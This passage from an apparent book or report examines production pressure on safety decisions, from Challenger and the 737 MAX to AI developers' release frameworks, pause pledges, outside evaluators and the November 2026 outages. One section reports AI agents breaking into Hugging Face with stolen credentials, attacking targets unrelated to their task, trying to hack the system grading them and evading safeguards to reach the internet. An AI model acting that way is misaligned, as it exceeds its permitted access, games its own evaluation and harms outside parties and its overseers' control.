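Some of the objections managers hear are wrong. An engineer may misread a result, ask for a test that cannot answer the question, or overlook the danger of waiting. Engineers also disagree with one another. Hardy testified that he discussed Thiokol's data with several of his key advisers during the break, and that none interpreted it differently from him. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says* reported that NASA officials later said Thiokol's data "didn't hold together". The launch showed that the engineers were right, but their evidence was weak in places, and a manager who delayed for every argument of similar strength might rarely launch.

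Giving everyone a permanent veto would make this worse. If 200 people could each block a restart, and each independently had a 1% chance of objecting by mistake, mistaken objections would block about 87% of restarts. People with a veto also have little reason to take risks, since colleagues will blame them for an accident but seldom for the effects of a delay. During the cold spell considered earlier, a single cautious engineer with a veto could have increased the danger to the public by blocking the restart.

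A temporary stop avoids most of this problem. Any engineer at the power-link firm could pause a restart by naming the condition the firm has not met. The independent engineer would then settle the matter within the 48 hours set by the contract. Managers would still decide questions that no agreed condition covers, such as whether to spend another month on a test that might reveal nothing. They could also ask the objector what result would change their mind. If the objector can't name one, the manager has a reasonable case for going ahead, as long as the written record includes the objection.

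Overruling an engineer is not proof of bad management. NASA's administrator knew what his senior officials objected to when he launched *Discovery* in 2006, whereas the people responsible for launching *Challenger* in 1986 did not know about the engineers' objections.

### How often people speak up

Boeing asked this question of employees whose job was partly to object. The FAA authorised some Boeing engineers to check on its behalf that aircraft met its rules, while Boeing continued to pay them. In 2016, during certification of the 737 MAX, Boeing surveyed these employees. The House committee that investigated the crashes obtained the results:

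- 39% of those who responded said they had perceived undue pressure.
- 29% said they were concerned about the consequences of reporting it.

Engineers can feel pressure and resist it, so the survey does not show that 39% of approvals were unsound. The respondents also worked on more than the MAX, and people with complaints may have been more likely to answer, or less likely if they distrusted the survey. Even so, these engineers had a legal role meant to make them independent of the production schedule. If more than a quarter of them worried about reporting pressure, employees without that role may well worry more.

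Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin found similar reluctance in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003). They interviewed 40 employees in industries such as consulting, finance and pharmaceuticals, and 85% recalled at least one time they felt unable to raise a concern with a boss. Many feared that colleagues would see them as negative or that speaking up would damage a relationship. The sample was small and few of the concerns involved physical danger, so the figure cannot be applied directly to a control room.

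The *Challenger* engineers spoke up at first. The Daily Herald reports that every engineer in Thiokol's conference room opposed the launch, including Brian Russell, then 31, who watched in dismay as the managers changed position. But only Boisjoly and Thompson kept arguing strongly during the break, and nobody in Utah told NASA that the engineers still objected. A manager checking whether an objection still stands should ask the person who raised it, by name, instead of asking the whole room whether anyone disagrees.

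### What the law protects

Whistleblower laws may help an engineer recover a job or lost pay after retaliation. They rarely stop a release, because a tribunal takes months or years and the owners want a decision within hours. The laws also differ widely in whom they cover.

A 2000 law known as AIR21 bars employers from punishing American aviation workers who report a suspected breach of aviation safety rules to the employer or the federal government. The law originally covered airlines and their contractors. After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress extended it to aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers. A worker who is punished has 90 days to complain to the Labor Department, which can order the employer to reinstate the worker and pay compensation.

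The biggest gap in AIR21's protection is for employees who report dangers that break no rule. An employee needs only a reasonable belief that a rule was broken, but a draft FAA review found that Boeing's flight-control software had complied with the agency's regulations. An engineer who said the design was legal but dangerous might have had trouble claiming protection. Cases can also be very slow. John Barnett, a former Boeing quality manager, filed a complaint in January 2017, and it had not reached a full hearing when he died in March 2024.

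California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that train the most powerful AI models. It protects employees who report a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could, in certain kinds of incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting system and send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report.

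SB 53's whistleblower protections apply only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They exclude contractors and may exclude researchers whose job is to train models. They cover reports to the authorities and to certain people within the company, but not posts on social media. Other California laws protect a wider range of employees who report suspected crimes or breaches of regulations. None of SB 53's whistleblower rules would help an engineer at the power-link firm, because the firm uses an AI tool but does not train such models.

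The European Union's whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It is broader than SB 53 because it covers contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. An employer that penalises someone who made a report has to prove that the penalty had another cause. Workers can report inside the company or go straight to the authorities, and the European Commission's AI Office has its own reporting channel. They can also go public in some circumstances, including when they have reasonable grounds to believe that the public faces imminent danger.

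The directive protects reports about breaches of particular EU laws, so an engineer still needs to identify a rule that the employer may have broken. The AI Act's duties take effect in stages, and an employer cannot breach one before it applies. Releasing an AI-made fix too early might not breach any of them anyway, since the Act mainly regulates AI systems and models, and software written with their help is often neither. The timetable is also a weakness, because an organisation has seven days to acknowledge a report and up to three months after that to respond, by which time the power link would have been running for weeks.

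British law, by contrast, can protect a worker who reasonably believes that somebody's health or safety is in danger, even if the employer hasn't broken a rule. That would suit the power-link engineer better. Anyone who may need to object should get legal advice early, because whether a report is protected can depend on who receives it. They should also keep a dated record of what they said and to whom, without copying confidential files they have no right to take.

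### Leaving or staying

An engineer whose objections have all failed can still resign. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after three years working on pretraining there and at OpenAI. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives", according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*.

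Coxon's case differs from a dispute over one release because he objected to the direction of the whole industry. Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* reports that he considered Anthropic's safety efforts sincere but thought no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses humans without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. Anthropic's managers could not have met that condition by running more tests.

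Coxon's departure drew a public admission from a senior colleague. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. According to Insider.gr, Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10% and said the company was doing its best. Hubinger stayed at Anthropic, and Coxon acknowledged that leaving would not slow the race on its own. Anthropic announced a delay to its next model less than three months later, but the timing does not show that Coxon's resignation contributed.

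Resigning can make a warning more believable, because the person gives up pay and status to deliver it. It also frees them from helping with work they think is wrong. But they lose access to the information they need to judge whether the danger is growing, and the employer may replace them with someone who objects less. If the most cautious people leave one after another, opposition to the next decision will be weaker.

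McDonald's career illustrates the case for staying. The Online Ethics Center notes that he remained at Thiokol after the disaster and told the Rogers Commission about the conference call. Thiokol demoted him after he testified, but restored him when members of Congress protested. He then led the redesign of the booster joints, which he could do because he still had a position and knew the motor well. Few employees can count on Congress to defend them, though, and someone who stays may slowly come to accept risks they once opposed.

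Coxon's own appeal depended on others staying. In the translation of his posts in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he asked researchers at AI companies whether they should keep their heads down or use the moment to demand different conditions. Staying is most valuable for those who still have some influence and have decided in advance which order they would refuse. At the power-link firm, an engineer might keep working after losing an argument about ten days of tests, but refuse to sign a statement that the tests were complete. If she resigns on the night of the restart, she should first make sure that someone outside the chain of command has her objection and the list of missing tests, because the restart may go ahead with no one left in the building who knows which tests are missing.

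## Holding back an AI model while competitors advance

A company that refuses to release an AI model risks more than the one job an engineer risks by refusing to sign off a release. It could lose its place in the market, because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, by Amodei's estimate in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A rival's launch date puts enough pressure on the schedule that nobody has to issue an ultimatum. The leading developers have published rules for when they will hold a model back, and in 2026 several of them had to decide whether to keep those rules.

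### How a release framework works

Anthropic calls its rules a Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its own a Preparedness Framework. Such a framework usually has four parts:

- A *capability threshold* describes something dangerous that a model might be able to do. One of OpenAI's thresholds covers a model that could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon.
- *Required safeguards* must be in place before the company releases a model that crosses the threshold. They include filters that block dangerous requests, and security to stop thieves from copying the model's weights, the numbers that training produces.
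- A named person or group decides. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, an internal advisory group makes a recommendation, the chief executive or someone he appoints decides, and a safety committee of the board can reverse the decision.
- An *exception* says when the company may change or relax the requirements.

The power link's release rule has the same structure but is easier to apply, because its engineers can count 600 clean trials and nobody can count "meaningful help". Even a numerical threshold can be hard to apply, as Anthropic found when it tried to measure how much AI was speeding up its own research. In August 2026 the company reported publicly that the speed-up was large, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the same report, where it put its central estimate just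 below two and called a figure above two plausible.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the private version and calculated from one of Anthropic's indicators that the speed-up was 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further after reading a second METR report on Anthropic and thought the company had crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

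With an estimate of 1.97, the decision depends on the burden of proof. A company that stops only if it is sure the figure is above two will carry on, while one that continues only if it is sure the figure is below two will stop and add safeguards. Before anyone runs the test, a framework should state which rule applies.

### Shorter tests and rival clauses

Complaints about rushed testing predate these disputes. In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of its GPT-4o model into about a week to meet a May launch date, and had planned the launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the time testers had to examine a model had fallen from months to days. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work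 more efficient and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

Neither report showed that a dangerous fault got through, and automation can shorten tests without weakening them. The party is more worrying, because it suggests that managers set the date before they had the evidence.

The same month, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework under which it might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Anthropic's policy at the time contained a similar provision.

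These clauses are based on the argument that a second dangerous model adds little risk once the first is available. The argument is fair for misuse, because someone who wants help with a weapon needs only one model that will give it. It is weak for accidents, because the rival's release does nothing to make the second model safer. If each model has a 5% chance of causing a serious accident, and the chances are independent, releasing both raises the total to almost 10%. A clause limited to misuse would be easier to defend than one that covers every kind of risk.

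### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards were not ready for them. It dropped that promise in a new version of its policy, effective 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and commits the company to publishing regular reports on the risks of its models.

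Anthropic's main argument was that if a careful developer stopped while its competitors carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would no longer be able to do useful safety research. It also said that tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that governments had been slower to act than it had hoped.

No accident or breach prompted the policy revision. Anthropic lost no revenue from it but gave up a promise that outsiders could hold it to. The change needed approval from Anthropic's board, which could have refused, but not from any regulator.

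The change has some merit. A pledge that a company does not intend to keep is dangerous because other people rely on it, and Anthropic announced the revision openly instead of quietly ignoring the old rule. But the new policy removes the pledge when rivals are close behind, which is when it mattered most. Nine months later, Anthropic delayed a training run anyway. Its executives can still choose to hold back a model, but outsiders now have to predict that choice instead of reading a rule.

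### OpenAI's pauses and the GPT-6.1 Astra decision

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to KTVU, they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw. Amodei (2026) notes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded their performance.

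OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI paused after another company had already suffered the breach, and the visible loss was a few weeks of training.

Another pause followed in September, when OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models and said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that an internal model had got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. The Associated Press (2026) links the pause to OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without permission. Both could have contributed.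 OpenAI set no date for resuming training, which made this pause potentially more expensive than August's, but this one also came after the agents had reached other people's systems.

On 28 September OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers had raised concerns. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. The company made the decision before customers had the model, but after two months of incidents with other models.

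Under the 2025 framework, Sam Altman or someone he had appointed would have had the final say among OpenAI's managers. The board's safety committee could have stopped a release that he approved. The attorneys general of California and Delaware secured that power for the committee when OpenAI restructured in 2025, and it applies even to a model that meets the company's written thresholds. Investors who wanted the model released had no comparable formal power and would have had to persuade Altman, or persuade the board to replace him.

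A board's legal authority to replace a chief executive may have little effect when investors and employees oppose the decision. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within five days, after investors objected and nearly all the staff threatened to leave. That dispute was not about a particular release.

The Astra decision is the best evidence from 2026 that a developer can hold a finished model while rivals keep releasing theirs. Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 six days before the decision, and it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. The amount OpenAI lost in sales by waiting is not public. The net cost may have been lower than it looks, because after the Hugging Face breach another runaway agent could have seriously damaged the company. A developer with the same test results but a clean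 recent record would have had less reason to wait.

Outside scientists welcomed OpenAI's decision to halt the model's rollout but wanted more information. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, and found it odd that anyone would debate holding it back. He added that OpenAI had released too little information to show how likely the model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of Oxford warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem may not fix the problem. He also thought decisions about holding back a model should not depend only on a company's voluntary process.

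### The game between two companies

Anthropic's argument for dropping its pledge can be written as a two-player game. Companies A and B each have a new model and can either wait for more safety work or release now. The numbers below are invented and rank the outcomes for each company, with higher numbers being better.

| | B waits | B releases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A waits | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
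| A releases | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A does better by making the same choice as B. If B waits, A gets 4 by waiting and 3 by releasing. If B releases, A gets 2 by releasing and 0 by waiting. When both wait, they sell safer models and neither loses customers. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag together but either can catch a hare alone. Waiting together and releasing together are both stable, but both companies would prefer to wait together.

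A has to choose before it knows what B will do. Let q be the chance that B waits. Waiting is worth 4q to A on average. Releasing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), which simplifies to q + 2. A should therefore wait if

4q > q + 2, or q > 2/3

A company that wants to wait will still release its model if it thinks there is a 40% chance that its rival will release one. More rivals make a release more likely. If the company has four rivals, and a release by any one of them would leave it behind, each must be about 90% likely to wait for there to be a two-thirds chance that all four will.

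Verification can raise q, A's estimate of the chance that B will wait, by providing evidence that B has stopped. It can also warn A early if B breaks the agreement, so that A can release its own model soon afterward and lose less by waiting alone. If that raises A's payoff for waiting alone from 0 to 1, A needs only a 50% chance that B will wait.

A legal minimum changes the payoffs directly. If any company that releases early pays a penalty f, A waits when it puts q, the chance that B will wait, above (2 − f)/3. With a penalty of 1, that threshold is one in three. With a penalty above 2, A waits whatever it expects B to do. If the regulator catches only half of early releases, the penalty must be twice as large to have the same effect.

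If releasing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the first company to release wins most of the customers, A now prefers to release even if it is sure that B will wait. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Stein saw in the stock market. Better information about B no longer helps, and unless the companies deal with each other repeatedly, only something like a penalty will make them wait.

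Nobody can observe which of these games AI developers are playing, and their public statements are weak evidence. In July more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary, according to Fortune (2026). Such statements fit the stag hunt, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also gain from saying that it wanted everyone to wait.

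Both versions treat the companies as equals. A company that is ahead can delay a release by less than its lead, without its rivals also waiting, and still come first. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei says Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months. The exception for a significant lead in Anthropic's February policy makes sense for this reason, but a company will lose the option to wait as rivals catch up.

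### Should the whole industry slow down?

Amodei and Altman both want coordination. In September Amodei proposed a slowdown that would start with placing outside evaluators in each company, continue with common limits among developers in democratic countries, and extend to other governments where possible. In 2023 he thought a pause made little sense because researchers could not learn much about controlling powerful models from the weak ones available then. He now argues that an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the danger, though he does not want training to stop altogether.

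Companies cannot simply agree among themselves to hold back their models, because competition law exists partly to prevent rivals from jointly holding back products. Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination would need government support. According to Lotz, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards and evolving limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Enforcing such a limit would first require an agreed way to measure it, and the argument over a factor of two suggests that would be hard.

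According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with the call for a slowdown. They have a serious case, because a slowdown delays useful products as well as dangerous ones. Amodei himself puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than six to twelve months in most cases, so a longer American pause could give the lead to developers whom American rules don't cover. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns.

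Zuckerberg's example is convincing if the danger lies in particular models, because each company can then test its own and hold back those that fail. It is less convincing if the danger comes from the general speed of development, because a developer can keep a model from its customers for months while using it every day to build the next one. METR found that Anthropic had not released the models behind its acceleration.

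Anthropic has a new rule meant to address this problem. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research that would make later models more capable. METR's report lists three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October, roughly one every five or six weeks, so two weeks is a noticeable part of the cycle. The effect on speed will still be modest, because researchers can keep using the previous model. Tech Trenches also objects that the rule exempts safety work and that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety work.

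Other critics think the companies' pauses are much too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The United States does not have that long a lead, so he wants it to pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate a deal with China. If the talks failed, he would resume as slowly as the competition allowed. His argument depends on how long it takes to learn to control very capable systems. Domestic rules could achieve a lot if Amodei is right that a year or two would help greatly, but they would mostly provide time to negotiate a treaty if Lifland is right.

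Some critics suspect the companies' motives. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026) accuses Amodei of spreading fears that conveniently hurt his competitors. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic disclosed its training delay to investors in October as a business risk, then presented it to the public in November as leadership on safety. Nobody outside the company saw the original start date or can confirm the new one. The Tech Trenches writer still believes the schedule changed, because a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk.

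A proposal can be good even if it serves the interests of the company making it. Large developers can bear the cost of testing rules more easily than small ones, so there is reason to apply the rules only to the most powerful models. A compulsory wait, by contrast, hurts the leading company most. Amodei argues that a leading company can start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers. Zvi replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the leader also draws its rivals into a faster race to build dangerous systems, and that Amodei admits a company can set an example from second place.

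### What outside checks can stop

Anthropic announced in October that it had given six METR employees company laptops, office space and access to internal systems. They may publish their findings without prior approval, subject to limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic compares them to the inspectors that regulators place inside large banks. But METR's staff are there at Anthropic's invitation and can only publish what they find, while bank inspectors work for an authority that can order a bank to stop an activity.

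Publication could still affect a release. In the game, an evaluator who confirms that a company has stopped training gives its rivals a reason to stop too. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that OpenAI has promised to admit evaluators in a similar way. Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, doubts that six people can audit a developer of this size, since they could spend most of their time reading internal documents. Six people could easily handle a narrower task, such as confirming the date a training run began.

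METR's earlier work shows how much outside reviews depend on the terms of access. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's (2026) *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which assessed another part of the August report, but the company made no redactions. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR studied Anthropic's internal data over about 11 weeks and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, but disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

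In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions. He said the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster, but accepted that removing them made METR's work harder to check. His concern about helping rivals speed up is reasonable. A government agency with a duty of secrecy could read the full evidence without passing it on, an advantage over published reviews.

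METR takes no payment for its evaluations and is funded by donations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, but AI companies do give it free access to their models. This ties METR to the companies much less than a fee would, but it still depends on them for access, much as the FAA depended on Boeing's staff.

The White House accord of September 2026 adds little power to stop a release. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes their pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, so a company that releases a model against an auditor's advice breaks a public promise but not the law. The accord may embarrass a company that refuses outside review. Illinois has also turned to audits. An audit compares a company's conduct with a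 standard, usually afterward, and can block a release only if the law requires the company to pass first.

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the revenue from a leading model. The developer may also rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic could have made its February revision lawfully under this rule. The law therefore makes it harder to abandon a limit in secret, but a company can still loosen one when a rival is about to release a model.

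The European Union has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information about the most capable general-purpose models, test them itself, and order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall one. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $50 billion in sales could be fined up to $1.5 billion, which would change the payoffs in the game if the company expected the Commission to act. These powers mainly concern models on the European market, so they offer much less protection against a model used only in its developer's laboratory.

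Amodei wants American law to go further. His proposal would let a regulator ban the release of a model that proved too dangerous and would require companies to assess risks before training a model or using it internally, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, called an earlier version of the idea a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that license American drivers and are known for long queues. Kahn (2026) answers in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation.

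Sacks has a point about queues, because a licensing office with too few experts could hold safe models for months. A fixed deadline would limit the delay. The regulator might have 60 days to object, with reasons, and the developer could release the model if it heard nothing. But allowing release by default also puts the burden of proof on the regulator, so the developer should have to submit complete test results before the 60 days begin.

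## Judging after a failure whether pressure caused it

Suppose the firm restarts the power link after 20 clean trials instead of 600, as the link's owners wanted, and a week later the link fails and blacks out part of one grid. Most people will blame the owners' impatience. They may be right, but they need evidence both that the owners' pressure led the firm to skip the tests and that the tests could have prevented the failure.

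### A procedure for finding the cause

An investigator can work in this order:

1. Build a timeline from logs, messages and test results that date from before the failure. Note when each person learned a fact as well as when it became true.
2. Find the step that somebody skipped or shortened, judged against the operator's own rules and its usual practice. If the firm never ran a certain test, haste can't explain why it was missing this time.
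3. Find out who wanted speed and why. If nobody can say where a deadline came from, record it as unexplained instead of guessing.
4. Ask whether the normal step would have caught the fault, if possible by running the skipped test on the version that failed.
5. Compare the change with similar ones that went well.

An investigator can use the earlier cost comparison to estimate roughly how much the skipped tests mattered. An untested fix had a 4% chance of failing and a tested one 0.5%. If the untested fix fails, the chance that testing would have prevented the failure is (4 − 0.5)/4, or 87.5%. If testing had lowered the risk only to 3%, that chance would be 25%. The investigator must also judge whether the engineers would have run the tests if the owners had said nothing. If the firm often waived tests anyway, and the investigator estimates a 60% chance that the engineers would have run them,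 the chance that pressure made the difference falls from 87.5% to just over half. Running the skipped test now gives better evidence than these averages because it shows whether the test finds this particular fault.

Investigators can easily neglect to compare failed changes with successful ones, because successful changes rarely prompt an investigation. Suppose a firm made 30 rushed changes and 170 fully tested ones over five years. If three of the rushed changes and two of the tested ones failed, the failure rates were 10% and about 1%. Someone who studied only the five failures would see three rushed changes and two tested ones, and might conclude that rushing hardly mattered. The difference in failure rates may partly reflect the kind of changes that firms rush, because they tend to hurry when something is already broken, and those changes may be riskier however long they are tested.

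### Hindsight bias and Leveson's method

People who know how something turned out tend to think it was more predictable than it was, which psychologists call *hindsight bias*. In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. He told some of them that a particular outcome had happened. They rated that outcome as more likely than people who hadn't been told did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know.

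Knowing the outcome also affects how experts judge other people's work. In 1991 Robert Caplan and colleagues asked 112 anaesthetists to review cases in which a patient was injured. Some reviewers read that the injury was temporary and others that it was permanent, with the rest of the case unchanged. Reviewers rated the care appropriate about 30 percentage points less often when they read that the injury was permanent.

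Managers send messages every week asking whether tests could finish by a certain day, and most are not followed by a failure. After a blackout, such a message looks like an order to cut corners. An investigator can reduce this hindsight bias by giving an outside engineer the files on several changes, including the one that failed, without revealing any of the outcomes. If the engineer would have released the failed change too, the decision was probably less reckless than it now looks.

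Nancy Leveson's method of accident analysis, called CAST, assumes that most people involved were trying to do a good job. The investigator lists everyone who was supposed to control the hazard, from the technician to the regulator. For each one, the investigator asks what they were responsible for, what they did, what they believed about the system, and which deadlines, budgets or missing information made their decision seem sensible at the time. Leveson treats phrases such as "should have" as warning signs of hindsight bias.

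Her method suits production pressure because pressure often works by changing what seems reasonable, as it probably did for Thiokol's managers. Explaining a decision doesn't settle who deserves blame, and a court can still decide that separately, even if the explanation can seem to excuse everyone. In practice, witnesses can also invent a sensible reason afterwards, so their explanations need checking against what they wrote before the failure.

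### The first explanation of the November outages

Between 12 and 17 November 2026, separate faults interrupted Microsoft 365, American air traffic, payments at JPMorgan Chase, departures at United Airlines, several Apple services, Marriott's website and a classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA). Senator Mark Warner blamed hurried security patches. The Business Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) reported within days that the causes were still unclear, but experts and US officials thought such patches were likely a major factor. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said companies' patching was at times causing short-term disruption. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, told Congress that nothing so far indicated the outages were related.

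The explanation was plausible because AI was uncovering flaws at a record rate and urgent patches had just disrupted services in public view. IBTimes UK's *Is AI Making the Internet Less Safe?* reports that on 21 October organisations around the world rushed to fix serious flaws that AI systems had helped researchers find in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. Banks, airlines and government services were among those affected, and CISA urged organisations to install the fixes or take vulnerable systems offline.

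Large computer systems also fail for ordinary reasons, and several unrelated failures sometimes happen in the same week. So each outage needs its own timeline.

### Microsoft 365

The Microsoft failure began in the gateway, the servers that receive users' requests and pass them to services such as email. ETV Bharat's *Hidden Soft Error, Heavy Load Among 3 Factors Caused Microsoft Outage* (2026) reproduces an explanation by Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive vice president. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) and IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) add times from the company's reports.

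| Time (UTC) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| July 2026 | Microsoft begins installing a fix on the gateway servers and completes the release over several weeks |
| 11 November | An unrelated problem takes nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity out of service |
| 12 November, 01:07 | Traffic from Teams, the meetings program, moves to the gateway that also handles email |
| 12 November, 16:20 | Email and other services fail at a busy time of day in North America |
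| 12 November, 19:20 | Engineers establish that the main problem is unavailable servers, not a surge in traffic |
| 13 November, 07:20 | Microsoft reverses the faulty change on part of the gateway |
| 14 November, 04:15 | Microsoft declares the incident over |

The July fix contained a defect in how the software handled locks. A lock lets one task at a time use a shared piece of data while others wait. Under certain loads, so many tasks waited for the same lock that the server stopped responding. The problem was worse on newer machines with more processor cores, which can run more tasks at once. Microsoft had run most of its load tests on weaker machines with fewer cores, and with a different mix of traffic.

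The extra Teams traffic and the missing capacity together triggered the defect on some servers, though neither would have caused an outage alone. Microsoft's traffic system then sent those servers' users to healthy servers, which became overloaded. The failure spread around the world because a separate fault had disabled the safeguards meant to keep it within one region. Engineers had to take each server out of service, restart it, install the repair and restart it again before returning it to use. This was office software, but IBTimes Australia reports that British hospitals cancelled some operations and that some staff went back to paper records.

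The evidence suggests that Microsoft's testing was unrepresentative rather than rushed. Nothing published so far shows that the company skipped a step, and it released the fix gradually. Another week of tests on the same laboratory machines would probably have found nothing, but a test on the newest servers with Teams and email traffic combined might well have exposed the defect.

Leveson's question is why the laboratory relied on weaker machines. Engineers may have thought it the cautious choice, since software that works on a weak server usually works on a strong one. Or a manager may have refused to pay for newer test servers, in which case cost pressure contributed without anyone being rushed. Microsoft has published nothing that would distinguish between these explanations.

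Some doubt remains. Microsoft's first statement, reproduced in *What caused massive Microsoft outage?* (2026), blamed an earlier "network capacity upgrade", but three days later Lamanna described a fix. Head Topics' *Recent Tech Outages Linked to Surge in Software Patches, Experts Say* adds that Microsoft did not specify what the fix was for. If the fix closed a security flaw, then a security patch did bring down the service, though the patch was a slow one. Microsoft has ruled out a cyberattack and the use of AI tools, but it investigated itself, so outsiders have only its word for this.

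Microsoft's planned repairs fit its account of the outage. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026), the company will divide the gateway into smaller zones and change how it redistributes traffic. These measures would limit the next cascade, whatever triggered it.

### The air-traffic ground stop

On 13 November the FAA grounded departing flights across the United States for more than four hours. The problem came from a network that the contractor L3Harris owns and runs to carry radar data and radio communications between air-traffic sites. L3Harris was replacing copper lines with optical fibre, which required a new device at each site to translate between the old equipment and the new line.

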